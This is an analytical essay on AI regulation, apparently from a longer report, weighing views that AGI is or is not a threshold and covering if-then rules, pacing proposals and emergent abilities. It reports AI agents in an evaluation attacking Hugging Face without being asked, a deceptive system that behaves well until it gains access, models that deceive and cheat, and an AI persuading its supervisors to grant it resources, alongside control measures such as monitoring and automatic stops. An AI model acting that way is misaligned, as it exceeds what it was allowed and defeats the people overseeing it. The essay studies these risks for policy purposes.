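AI companies may be another exception. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), the company's staff were copying short pieces of code out of chatbots in 2023, and by May 2026 its Claude models were writing over 80 per cent of the code it merged. An AI developer can use a new model in its own research before releasing it, without needing a regulator's permission or having to retrain reluctant staff. If this speeds up work on the next model, capabilities inside the company could pull far ahead while insurers, for example, are still working out how to use the previous one.

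Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI research has bottlenecks of its own, including the cost of computing and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas. They add that even unlimited progress in methods would leave innovation and diffusion moving at human speed. But they admit they could be wrong about the bottlenecks. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, might then cause "some discontinuities in impact", so they want early warning systems for it. In a footnote to their guide, they say their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if anyone achieves recursive self-improvement. In *At a glance*, published in August 2026, they listed early evidence from two case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, though this could change.

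Their warning system would not monitor for AGI, because an AI system could match people at most tasks and be unable to improve itself, or the reverse. The shutdown test in Glenn's slides, which checks for abilities such as self-improvement, is closer to what they want than his definition of AGI is.

### Capability and power

Many people who fear AGI worry that people will lose control of it and care little about how fast offices adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor answer by distinguishing capability, a system's capacity to solve specified tasks correctly, from power, its ability to change its environment. Unlike capability, power depends on what people connect the system to. They cite Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who describes "powerful AI" as able to prove unsolved theorems, order materials and direct experiments. Proving theorems is a capability, but a system can't order materials until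 somebody gives it an account and a budget.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI capabilities to keep rising indefinitely, but they think people can prevent this from turning into power. People who expect superintelligence tend to assume that a sufficiently capable system will get power whatever anyone does, so they concentrate on giving it the right aims. In Narayanan and Kapoor's view, operators can keep control by giving a system access only to what its task requires, monitoring it, making its actions reversible and having it stop automatically when it passes a safety limit. Businesses have their own reasons to take such precautions. Waymo was cautious and now leads the self-driving car industry, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the same incentives failed in social media, where it is hard to prove that a particular product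 caused a particular harm.

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that a system gains access gradually, by behaving well in less important jobs. But a deceptive system might behave well only until it had the access it needed. The paper calls deception an engineering problem and notes that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI systems to detect deception. These methods may work, but safety then depends on detection improving at least as fast as deception does.

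Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion matters for control, since a system that could talk its supervisors into anything could get them to give it an account and a budget. The prediction is narrower than it sounds, because Narayanan and Kapoor give little weight to tests in which people forfeit a small bonus to charity, which people often give to anyway.

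In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part in the attack. Nobody had decided to give them access to Hugging Face's computers. Narayanan and Kapoor could say that people designed the test badly and can design the next one better. But the barriers around an AI system are mostly software, so the distinction between capability and power is weakest for a system that can break into software.

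They also leave out military AI, which they say needs separate treatment, although Aschenbrenner and Hendrycks expect the most dangerous effects there. They argue that no country will keep a long lead in AI, because hundreds of thousands of people know how to build it and most of them work for private companies that can't keep secrets on that scale. In May 2025 they put Chinese companies at most six to twelve months behind American ones. A lead of that size matters little if the benefits take decades to spread through an economy, but it might matter more to a military that could use a new weapon immediately.

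### Why an announcement would settle nothing

Narayanan and Kapoor call nuclear weapons an "anti-analogy" for AGI, because they think the arrival of AGI would be neither observable nor immediate in its effects. The scientists of the Manhattan Project knew they had succeeded when the bomb exploded. The bomb had immediate effects, contributing to a quick end to the Second World War and then reordering world politics. When OpenAI released its o3 model in April 2025, the economist Tyler Cowen thought it was AGI, while others saw a marginal improvement. A better version of o3 might beat people at a wide range of tasks, and so satisfy some definitions of AGI, but still be unable to learn a skill from experience without retraining.

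Narayanan and Kapoor think a company's announcement that it had built AGI would give nobody a reason to act differently. The company would have strong commercial motives for making the claim, and a regulator would learn nothing from it about what the system could do or who was using it. For the same reason, they consider a Manhattan Project for AGI misguided, since a government would not know when it had finished or how much more to spend.

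Politicians still respond to announcements. In autumn 2026 Alexandr Wang, a co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy* who now runs AI at Meta, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving". Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* quotes a member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, who responded by calling for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Wang seems to have been reacting to an Anthropic mathematician's claim to have proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help, which nobody had yet verified. Narayanan and Kapoor were wrong if they meant that such statements have no consequences. They have a better case that the statements are a bad basis for law, since neither Wang's statement nor the mathematician's claim identified a dangerous system.

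None of this rules out another kind of legal threshold. Speed limits are useful even though nothing special happens to a car at 70 miles an hour. Lawmakers could attach duties to a measured ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks, without waiting for anyone to announce AGI. Narayanan and Kapoor would then ask why those duties should fall on the developer.

### Extraordinary interventions

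Thompson accepts their economics but rejects their view of the risks. As they describe his argument, dangerous abilities can emerge in AI that its own developers did not anticipate. He thinks this makes AI different from earlier general-purpose technologies and justifies "extraordinary" regulation that stops companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Thompson did not say exactly what he meant by extraordinary, so Narayanan and Kapoor proposed three marks of such an intervention:

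- It is precautionary, meaning that it restricts an activity because of harm that someone expects and not harm that has occurred. It is more extraordinary still if a milder measure would work.
- It burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal misuses.
- It bypasses the normal process of government, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

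They treat these as matters of degree. The more of them a measure has, the better its justification must be.

An executive order blocking the release of a model might have all three marks. A licensing system passed by Congress would bypass nothing, although it would still be precautionary. The mark about responsibility fits misuse far better than loss of control. A thief who robs a bank with the help of an AI system is to blame for the robbery, but if the system robs the bank without anyone asking it to, the obvious party to hold responsible is the company that built or ran it. So the marks count more heavily against rules meant to keep AI away from criminals than against Glenn's licences, which are meant largely to control what AGI itself does.

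Narayanan and Kapoor use two American cases to show how governments overreach. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first draft would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making instructions on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who had knowingly aided a crime. The federal government also restricted exports of encryption software, proposed that such software include a way in for the authorities, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action later undid the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

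These are good examples of lawmakers seeing a technology's dangers more clearly than its uses. But an AI agent might do much of an attacker's work, whereas a bomb manual only gives instructions and encryption can only hide a plot. Narayanan and Kapoor also mention a case that points the other way. Terrorists' use of dynamite helped bring about wider FBI surveillance, and Americans accepted it.

Their larger objection is that restrictions would have to keep growing. Nuclear nonproliferation has required a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy and sometimes force, and it has been somewhat enforceable because a bomb requires enriched uranium. They see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. The techniques are well known, and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only months behind the best closed ones. A government serious about keeping capabilities out of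 the wrong hands would need to restrict open-weight models, license releases and perhaps control where researchers could travel. They argue that supporters of restrictions should say in advance where they would stop.

Supporters can reply that advanced chips are a physical bottleneck, which is why MIRI's draft treaty counts them. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the cost of training a given capability to keep falling, so inspectors would have to monitor ever smaller clusters. MIRI's proposed ban on research into more efficient training would slow this, but it would also extend the rules from data centres to what scientists may study.

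Some people who doubt that there is a threshold still support approving AI systems in advance. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti's call for a treaty, dismisses the idea that AI is near a sharp transition to runaway superintelligence. But it still prioritizes having independent experts who can test and approve the more powerful systems, citing aviation and nuclear energy as precedents.

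### Resilience and nonproliferation

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences against misuse outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a fraudster, so training it to refuse will either annoy marketers or fail to stop fraudsters. Email filters, secure browsers and trained employees work against fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them.

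Narayanan and Kapoor take the internet's early history as their model for cybersecurity. Self-spreading malicious programs did billions of dollars of damage, and fifteen-year-olds took down leading shopping sites and search engines, but governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. Companies paid outsiders to report flaws, tested software automatically and distributed fixes faster. Some of the testing tools, which anyone can download, have for years found flaws on a scale that no human could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Narayanan and Kapoor want similar help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, including AI-assisted searches for weaknesses and rewards for experts who report them. They don't claim that this will be painless.

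They argue that a biological attack requires not only information but also materials, equipment and skills that are hard to learn from text. Companies that make synthetic DNA could screen orders better, and governments could track access to dangerous materials. Trusted experts could try to make dangerous compounds with AI's help and report any gaps they found. These measures would also help against attackers who don't use AI.

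The record in cybersecurity offers only limited support for this part of the programme. A software company can repair millions of computers overnight, but nobody can repair people's immune systems that way. Screening is also a chokepoint, though a different one from the model. If one successful attack could kill millions of people, the downstream defences have to be almost perfect, a standard that Narayanan and Kapoor consider unrealistic for nonproliferation.

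Resilience also takes time to build because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the American government is not good at this. In May 2026 they were still waiting for concrete federal action even on measures that most sides support, such as transparency and auditing requirements. If new capabilities become widely available within months and a hospital needs years to prepare, a delay of a few months is valuable. They accept that testing models before release could give defenders some of that time, so although they reject nonproliferation as the main defence, they do not reject every restriction.

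Building resilience can conflict with controlling a superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor list many measures that would be useful whatever AI turns out to be, including early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Other measures, such as encouraging open-weight models and having several regulators compete, would help if AI is normal but could make a superintelligence harder to control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend pursuing these too, cautiously, while staying ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so a government that changed its mind about open weights might do so too late.

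Narayanan and Kapoor don't think estimates of the probability of catastrophe can settle the conflict. In early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further observations then resolved the question. Narayanan and Kapoor think the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system acts disastrously against its developers' intentions, is uncertain in the same way, because research might show that the true risk is zero. They would fund that research, but they would not restrict people's freedom on the basis of a belief that reasonable people can reject. A supporter of restrictions can answer that astronomers had years to keep looking, whereas someone might build the dangerous system before research on AI is finished.

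### Critics of the idea of AGI

Henry Farrell, a political scientist, and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, reject the idea of AGI more completely. In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they trace the idea to 1990s science fiction in which a machine of human-level intelligence rapidly became superintelligent. They build on a 2025 article in *Science* by Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* holds that it is a mistake to see large models mainly as intelligent agents. Farrell and Shalizi compare the models to markets and bureaucracies, which condense more information than any person could handle into something usable, such as a price or a census category.

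Every such summary leaves something out, and somebody usually gains from the omission. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into grades so that buyers wouldn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners learned to mix just enough good grain into poorer grain to earn the whole lot a better grade, at the farmers' expense. Farrell and Shalizi want social scientists to look for the same kind of effect where organisations use AI, and they don't expect any level of intelligence to remove it. Much of officials' work is choosing between aims that have no common measure. In the 1930s, American relief officials had to weigh immediate help for the unemployed against stimulating the economy, and no amount of computation would have given them the right balance.

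Farrell and Shalizi also report an example of how belief in AGI can affect government before AGI exists. Soon after the 2024 election, one of them asked someone close to DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, whether dismissing large numbers of experts might damage national security. The person replied that AGI would arrive in 2026 and the government would have to eliminate most of the jobs anyway. This is one anonymous conversation, but Farrell and Shalizi identify speculation about AGI as one of several causes of the cuts.

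The account of AI as a social technology is more convincing about chatbots than about agents. Markets aren't intelligent agents either, but they can still crash without anyone intending it, which is why governments have rules specifically for them. Calling AI a social technology therefore doesn't settle whether it has dangers that need their own rules.

Borhane Blili-Hamelin and colleagues (2025), whose work Narayanan and Kapoor recommend, want researchers to stop treating AGI as the field's guiding goal. They argue that the label makes people with different aims appear to agree, and that researchers should say which engineering and social goals they are pursuing. Their advice is about what scientists should try to build, so a legislator could accept all of it and still want a law for companies that keep trying to build AGI.

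Other critics object that AGI draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing. After President Trump proposed at the United Nations in September 2026 that people call AI "super intelligence", *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) argued that such language misdirects public concern and derails policy. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) suggests that the companies building superintelligence have a motive to call it inevitable, because they can then present themselves as the only people able to keep everyone safe. Narayanan and Kapoor likewise think that, if AI is a normal technology, discrimination, surveillance, inequality and the loss of particular occupations deserve far more attention than catastrophes caused by AI systems themselves.

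Concern about AGI probably crowds out concern about these harms at some institutions but not others. Bengio's account of the UN's scientific panel suggests that concern about these harms crowded out concern about AGI there.

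## The case for acting early without a line at AGI

Governments can prepare for dangerous AI without deciding whether AGI is a threshold. Some legal researchers want them to build expertise now and leave most of the rules for later. Many safety researchers prefer rules for particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons, that apply whatever else a system can do. In 2026, employees and executives of the leading AI companies also began asking for slower progress. The three approaches rest on different assumptions about what is coming, though many people support all of them.

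### Capacity before rules

Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, argue that governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but spend freely on becoming able to regulate well later. They make four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility that someone will develop transformative AI within ten years.
- Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what benefits and risks they will bring, or how best to govern them.
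- A technology with such large civilian and military uses will inevitably need some government oversight.
- Building the capacity for that oversight takes years, so governments can't wait until the technology exists.

None of these mentions AGI. Winter and Bullock define transformative AI by its effect, as Karnofsky did, and leave it to others to judge whether it will arrive.

Winter and Bullock reject leaving AI to the market, although they share some of the worries of people who favour that. They think overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because cheap nuclear energy would have reduced air pollution. But hardly anyone thinks private buyers should be free to acquire nuclear weapons, and Winter and Bullock expect governments to step in just as surely if AI gains comparable military uses. They think people who want no regulation usually assume,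 without saying so, that AI won't become that powerful. A government that realises too late that it has to intervene is also likely to do so clumsily, which should worry anyone who dislikes regulation.

Winter and Bullock also reject strict precaution. If the law forbade AI systems until their developers had proved them safe, nobody could build transformative AI for the foreseeable future. Supporters of precaution say that even a small chance of catastrophe justifies this. They answer that AI might also prevent a catastrophe, such as a pandemic, and that authoritarian states would continue the research. Winter and Bullock also doubt that lawmakers can write good rules for a technology that doesn't exist yet. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law on home taping, and the personal computer made it mostly obsolete almost at once. The same objection applies to Glenn's licences for AGI, which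 would need detailed standards for a system nobody has seen.

Winter and Bullock most want information. A rule proposed by the Biden administration would have required about five companies to report their security measures and safety test results to the Commerce Department. Winter and Bullock put the burden at roughly one email every few months. The government dropped the rule after President Trump revoked the order behind it. Companies would also publish their less sensitive information for outsiders to study, and auditors would check whether each company's safety policy was adequate and followed. A federal law would protect employees who report a serious danger even when nobody has broken the law. For example, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in software, and Winter and Bullock think a company could probably have released a similar model without warning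 and broken no law.

Governments would also need people who understand the information. Britain gives its AI Security Institute roughly ten times as much money as the American equivalent, and Winter and Bullock consider even the British budget far too small. They suggest a reserve corps of private experts that the American government could call on in an emergency. They want official standards for protecting trained models from theft, and companies might have to meet these standards to win federal contracts. An agency would define which models count as frontier models, because it can update a definition faster than Congress can amend a statute. Congress would not block state AI laws until it had decided what federal law should replace them.

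Narayanan and Kapoor support several of these measures too, so a government could adopt much of the programme without first deciding whether AI is a normal technology.

Winter and Bullock call their approach radical because they would spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on it. They argue that even if a measure has a 95 per cent chance of being a waste, the other 5 per cent justifies it a thousand times over.

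The arithmetic supports Winter and Bullock when a measure is cheap. Suppose a testing agency costs $1 billion and has a 5 per cent chance of making any difference, and the disaster it might prevent would cost $10 trillion. The agency pays for itself if, when it does make a difference, it lowers the chance of disaster by 0.2 percentage points. That seems achievable. If the agency cost $100 billion, though, it would have to lower the chance by 20 percentage points, which few agencies could promise. Whether a measure is worth its cost therefore depends on how much good it does when it works, but Winter and Bullock ask only for "some positive impact".

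Their argument would also justify policies they reject. Someone could easily claim a 5 per cent chance of success for an international ban on frontier AI, which they consider bad policy. They avoid this conclusion by giving lost innovation a lot of weight and public spending almost none. But much of the value of innovation is that it makes people richer, so it is odd to count a dollar that industry fails to earn and ignore a dollar that taxpayers lose. Chances to pass laws are limited too. Winter and Bullock themselves point out that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023, so a senator who uses one of those chances on a probably useless measure gives up the chance to pass a better one. The sensible version of their claim is that governments should spend much more than they do now and start with the measures most likely to help.

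They also say the harm to innovation would be negligible. This is believable for occasional reports and whistleblower protection, though they concede that a badly drafted whistleblower law could help employees steal trade secrets. They admit audits are a heavier burden. Security good enough to keep out a foreign intelligence service would be heavier still, because it slows research by limiting who can see the code and who can join a project.

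Another objection is that officials with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock leave emergency powers out of their programme for this reason. They cite the dispute between Anthropic and the Department of War, in which the government appeared to use powers meant for wartime to punish the company over a contract. Testing models and hiring experts are harder to abuse. But an agency that can only test and report couldn't stop a dangerous model if it found one, and might have to wait for Congress to act.

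### Rules tied to specific dangers

A legislature can shorten that wait by passing a conditional rule in advance. Under such a rule, called an if-then commitment, a developer whose system can do a certain dangerous thing must have certain safeguards in place before going further. For example, if tests show that a model could help a person with basic scientific training make a known pathogen, the developer must block such requests and protect the model against theft before releasing it. If no model ever reaches that level, the rule costs little more than the tests.

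The main reason to tie rules to dangers is that the dangers may arrive at different times, some of them before AGI on any definition. Sarma and colleagues recommend matching each policy to the relevant evidence. Safeguards against hacking should depend on whether a new capability helps attackers more than defenders, while policies for workers can wait until jobs and wages start to change.

By the summer of 2026, officials had already restricted AI models without needing to decide whether any of them was AGI. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, because officials had found similar capabilities in it.

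Alaga and Schuett had proposed a version of this for the whole industry in *Coordinated Pausing*. Under their scheme, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses certain research and notifies the other developers, who pause related work too. They resume once they have adequate safeguards.

Companies have mostly written their own commitments. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the original policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. If capabilities outran the safeguards, Anthropic would stop. PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which said that in that case the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models."

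The AI safety blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives Anthropic's policy a mixed review in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic built stronger safeguards, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote similar frameworks, and California and New York later passed laws requiring them. But the policy did not produce agreement on how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology. A model could pass some tests and fail others, and experts would still disagree about whether it gave real help to someone trying to make a weapon.

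In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version and dropped the commitment to pause. PC Gamer reported that the company saw little point in pausing while its rivals did not. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic has replaced a fixed barrier with its own judgement that the benefits of a release exceed the risks. Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy, although many outsiders had understood the commitment as binding.

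Anthropic withdrew its promise to stop just as competition made it expensive to keep, which is strong evidence against relying on a company's promise but much weaker evidence against if-then rules in general. A company that pauses alone loses customers to its rivals, but a law would make all of them pause on the same test result. Governments can also set conditions as customers, without passing a new law. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) proposes that public bodies set triggers for the systems they use, so that certain capabilities or kinds of incident automatically lead to stricter access controls, independent review or suspension.

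However, a law would not fix every weakness of if-then rules. They cover only the dangers that someone thought to list, and they are based on what a system can do, while the danger sometimes lies in what it chooses to do. Before July 2026, a capability test would have shown that OpenAI's agents could break into computers, which the evaluation was meant to measure, but not that they would attack Hugging Face without being asked to. If-then rules therefore work better against misuse than against loss of control.

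If a new, very general model crossed the thresholds for hacking, biology and autonomous research at once, its developer would have to put every required safeguard in place on the same day. Narrow rules would then work much like the AGI category their supporters wanted to avoid, although nobody would have had to define AGI.

### Pacing

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers included chief executives and chief scientists (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but said that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Winter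 and Bullock want something similar.

The signers wanted government help because a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors and hardly delays the technology. Each company might still prefer that everyone slow down, which is why Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Anthropic's decision in February fits this description well.

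In September, Dario Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling for an immediate slowdown. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour. Current models do deceive and cheat, so researchers could make good use of extra time. He believes even a year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

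He changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up AI research and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worries that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gives no calculation for this, but he is reasoning from a real attack.

Amodei proposes three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators roughly the access its own employees have, as banking supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, especially China.

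Anthropic took the first step on its own, and the arrangement has already run into difficulty. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, but they can't see customer data or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, but it can require redactions. When METR assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) still gives METR's main conclusions about risk and describes what is missing. Readers have to trust METR for much of the rest, which is still better than having to trust Anthropic.

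Anthropic said the redactions removed information that could help its rivals. If so, thorough audits expose valuable secrets and burden companies more than Winter and Bullock suggest.

Critics also doubt that the evaluators have enough people or independence. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell says six people cannot audit a frontier lab. Large banks have teams of examiners and decades of practice. CNA adds that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company. That removes one conflict of interest, but an evaluator may still hesitate to offend a company that can choose not to invite it back.

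In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei asks for legislation that would have the government or organisations it licenses test frontier models, and let officials block both their release and their use inside the company. He also wants a "speed limit" that would make companies wait before using a much more capable new model to improve the next one. Anthropic now waits 14 days, with an exception for safety research. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days.

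Requiring each model to wait before it can help build the next slows progress most when progress would otherwise be fastest. With a 90-day wait, a company can complete only about four rounds a year, however fast the models work. A 14-day wait would allow 26.

The speed limit is also a less extraordinary measure, by Narayanan and Kapoor's standards, than a ban on releasing models that criminals might misuse. It is a precaution, but it restricts the company that would be responsible if its own research got out of control.

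But someone still has to decide which models count. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI "above a specified capability level". That level doesn't have to be AGI, and it could rise as safety research catches up. The industry hasn't agreed on a level. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, point out that companies might limit capabilities, computing power or the share of their resources they put into new models, each of which would slow a different kind of progress.

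The most common objection is that the leading companies would benefit. Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for frontier labs favour firms that can afford large legal teams and let them keep newcomers out. He also complains that Amodei has no plan for controlling the officials who could shut AI down. A Chinese state newspaper, quoted in Alberto Romero's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, accused the United States of seeking "regulatory monopolies". Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei wrote his first essay, and a reputation for caution may have helped it.

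Some of this is fair. Amodei himself says that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and if everyone slows down equally, the leading companies keep their lead. But a small company far from the frontier would escape most of the rules until it caught up. Anthropic has also given up time for its position. It delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while Google released four new frontier models between mid-October and mid-November. Amodei calls the delay very substantial in a field where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He also told legislators not to trust companies like his own to regulate themselves. The companies' self-interest is a good reason to let someone else draft the law, but it doesn't show that limiting the pace of development is unnecessary.

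People who want stronger measures think Amodei asks for too little. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz worries that a company could write risk reports that satisfy the law but contain nothing useful, and that tests achieve little unless somebody acts on the results. He also finds Amodei's reasons for opposing a full pause incomplete. Amodei says authoritarian states might build AI first, but that would not be a reason to reject a pause they had joined. Amodei's other reasons are the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, for which Mowshowitz sees no argument.

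Coordination would also need political support. Leicht and Singer reported in September that Trump wasn't interested and that Beijing had dismissed the calls as "fearmongering". Companies that agreed among themselves to slow down might break competition law. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the administration to veto any AI regulation they pass (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

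### Which premises these positions need

All of these positions drop the claim that AGI marks a difference in kind, but they differ in how much of the rest of the argument they keep.

| Position | Difference in kind | Plausible | Soon | Irreversible | Institutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity before rules | no | transformative AI, as a possibility | as a possibility | no | existing ones fall short |
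| Rules for specific dangers | no | no | no | no | someone can test and enforce |
| Pacing | no, but progress must be speeding up | very capable AI | yes | no, but it helps | both claims |

Rules for specific dangers need the fewest assumptions, because they take effect when a trigger is met and don't require a forecast of when that will happen. A rule about pathogens makes sense even if nobody ever builds AGI. The trigger must still leave enough time to prepare, so if a safeguard takes three years to develop, the trigger has to be met at least three years before the safeguard is needed.

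Winter and Bullock are willing to spend almost without limit, which makes sense only if the stakes are enormous. Someone who expects AI to matter about as much as the internet could support the same agencies with ordinary budgets.

The case for pacing depends most on timing. Amodei's argument requires dangers to be growing faster than people can learn to control them. It doesn't require permanent harm, since the internet could recover from the attack he fears. If AI speeds up AI research only slightly, a new model would not achieve much in 90 days, so his waiting period would prevent very little, and the companies would lose little by waiting too.

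## Whether capabilities jump or grow smoothly

Rules that take effect when a model passes a test work best if abilities build up gradually, because officials can then see dangerous abilities coming. If abilities appear suddenly, a harmless model can be followed by a dangerous one. Sudden jumps would also support the view that AGI is a threshold, since a jump in what systems can do is the most direct meaning of comparing AGI to a phase transition. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether language models make such jumps.

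### The dispute over emergent abilities

Developers train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Its average prediction error, called the loss, falls smoothly and predictably as they add computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). Wei, Tay and colleagues reported in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) that particular skills often don't improve this way. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and described its arrival as a phase transition. On one arithmetic test, which included adding three-digit numbers, the scores of OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters.

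A model's failure at a task could therefore mislead researchers about what larger models of similar design can do. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance at telling whether a word had the same meaning in two sentences, and its developers suspected that its design was the cause. Google later trained PaLM, which had a broadly similar design and about three times as many parameters, and it beat chance. But Wei and colleagues did not claim that each ability has a fixed threshold. Google's LaMDA models needed 68 billion parameters for the arithmetic that GPT-3 managed with 13 billion, and better training data might lower the number further.

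*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a test gives credit for a sum only if every digit is right. If a model gets each digit right with probability p, and its errors are independent, it gets all L digits of an answer right with probability p^L. As models grow, p can rise steadily while p^L stays near zero for a long time and then climbs steeply.

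The jump disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues counted the digits GPT-3 got wrong instead of marking whole answers right or wrong. When they asked more questions, they found that even the smallest GPT-3 models did better than chance. Over 92 per cent of the emergent abilities that researchers had catalogued in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. The team also produced apparent jumps in image models, where they knew of no earlier reports of jumps, by scoring the models more harshly.

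Some of Wei's own results fit this explanation. GPT-3 needed 13 billion parameters for three-digit sums but 175 billion for four- or five-digit sums, and a longer answer gives a model more chances to make a mistake. Wei and colleagues doubted that scoring explained everything, because some emergent abilities appeared on multiple-choice questions, which don't require a long answer. But Schaeffer and colleagues found that LaMDA's jumps on multiple-choice questions also disappeared when they scored the probability it gave to each option instead of only its top choice.

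The study doesn't show that AGI can be predicted, although Stanford HAI, a research institute at the university where the three worked, wrote about it under the heading "Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Foreseeable". Schaeffer and colleagues were rescoring tests on which others had already reported jumps. To forecast a new ability, someone has to think of testing for it, choose the right partial measure in advance, and know how that measure relates to success on the whole task.

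### A task with fifty steps

Suppose a task takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets 90 per cent of steps right completes the task about 0.5 per cent of the time (0.9⁵⁰). At 99 per cent accuracy, it succeeds about 60 per cent of the time.

| Accuracy per step | Success on 50 steps | Task length with about a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 95% | 8% | 14 steps |
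| 99% | 60% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 95% | 693 steps |

The task lengths come from a formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025). A model with accuracy p per step has a chance s of completing a task of ln(s)/ln(p) steps. Raising accuracy per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent is a gain of less than one percentage point, but it lets the model complete a task about ten times longer with the same chance of success. Progress can therefore seem to slow on a test of short questions while the model becomes able to complete much longer tasks.

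Both sides can claim this example. Schaeffer could say that nothing sudden happened, and that anyone who measured single steps could have predicted the result. Wei could say that nobody can use a program that fails 199 times out of 200, whereas plenty of people can use one that works 60 per cent of the time. A government needs to measure both the single steps and the whole task. The danger depends on completing the whole task, since a half-correct recipe for a pathogen doesn't produce a pathogen, but improvement on the single steps gives warning that the danger is coming.

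How much warning they give depends on how fast errors fall. If the error rate starts at 10 per cent and halves every year, success on the 50-step task rises from 0.5 per cent to 8, 28 and then 53 per cent over three years. A regulator who tested the model annually would have time to respond. If the error rate halves every month, the same rise takes three months, which is less time than most legislatures need to pass a law.

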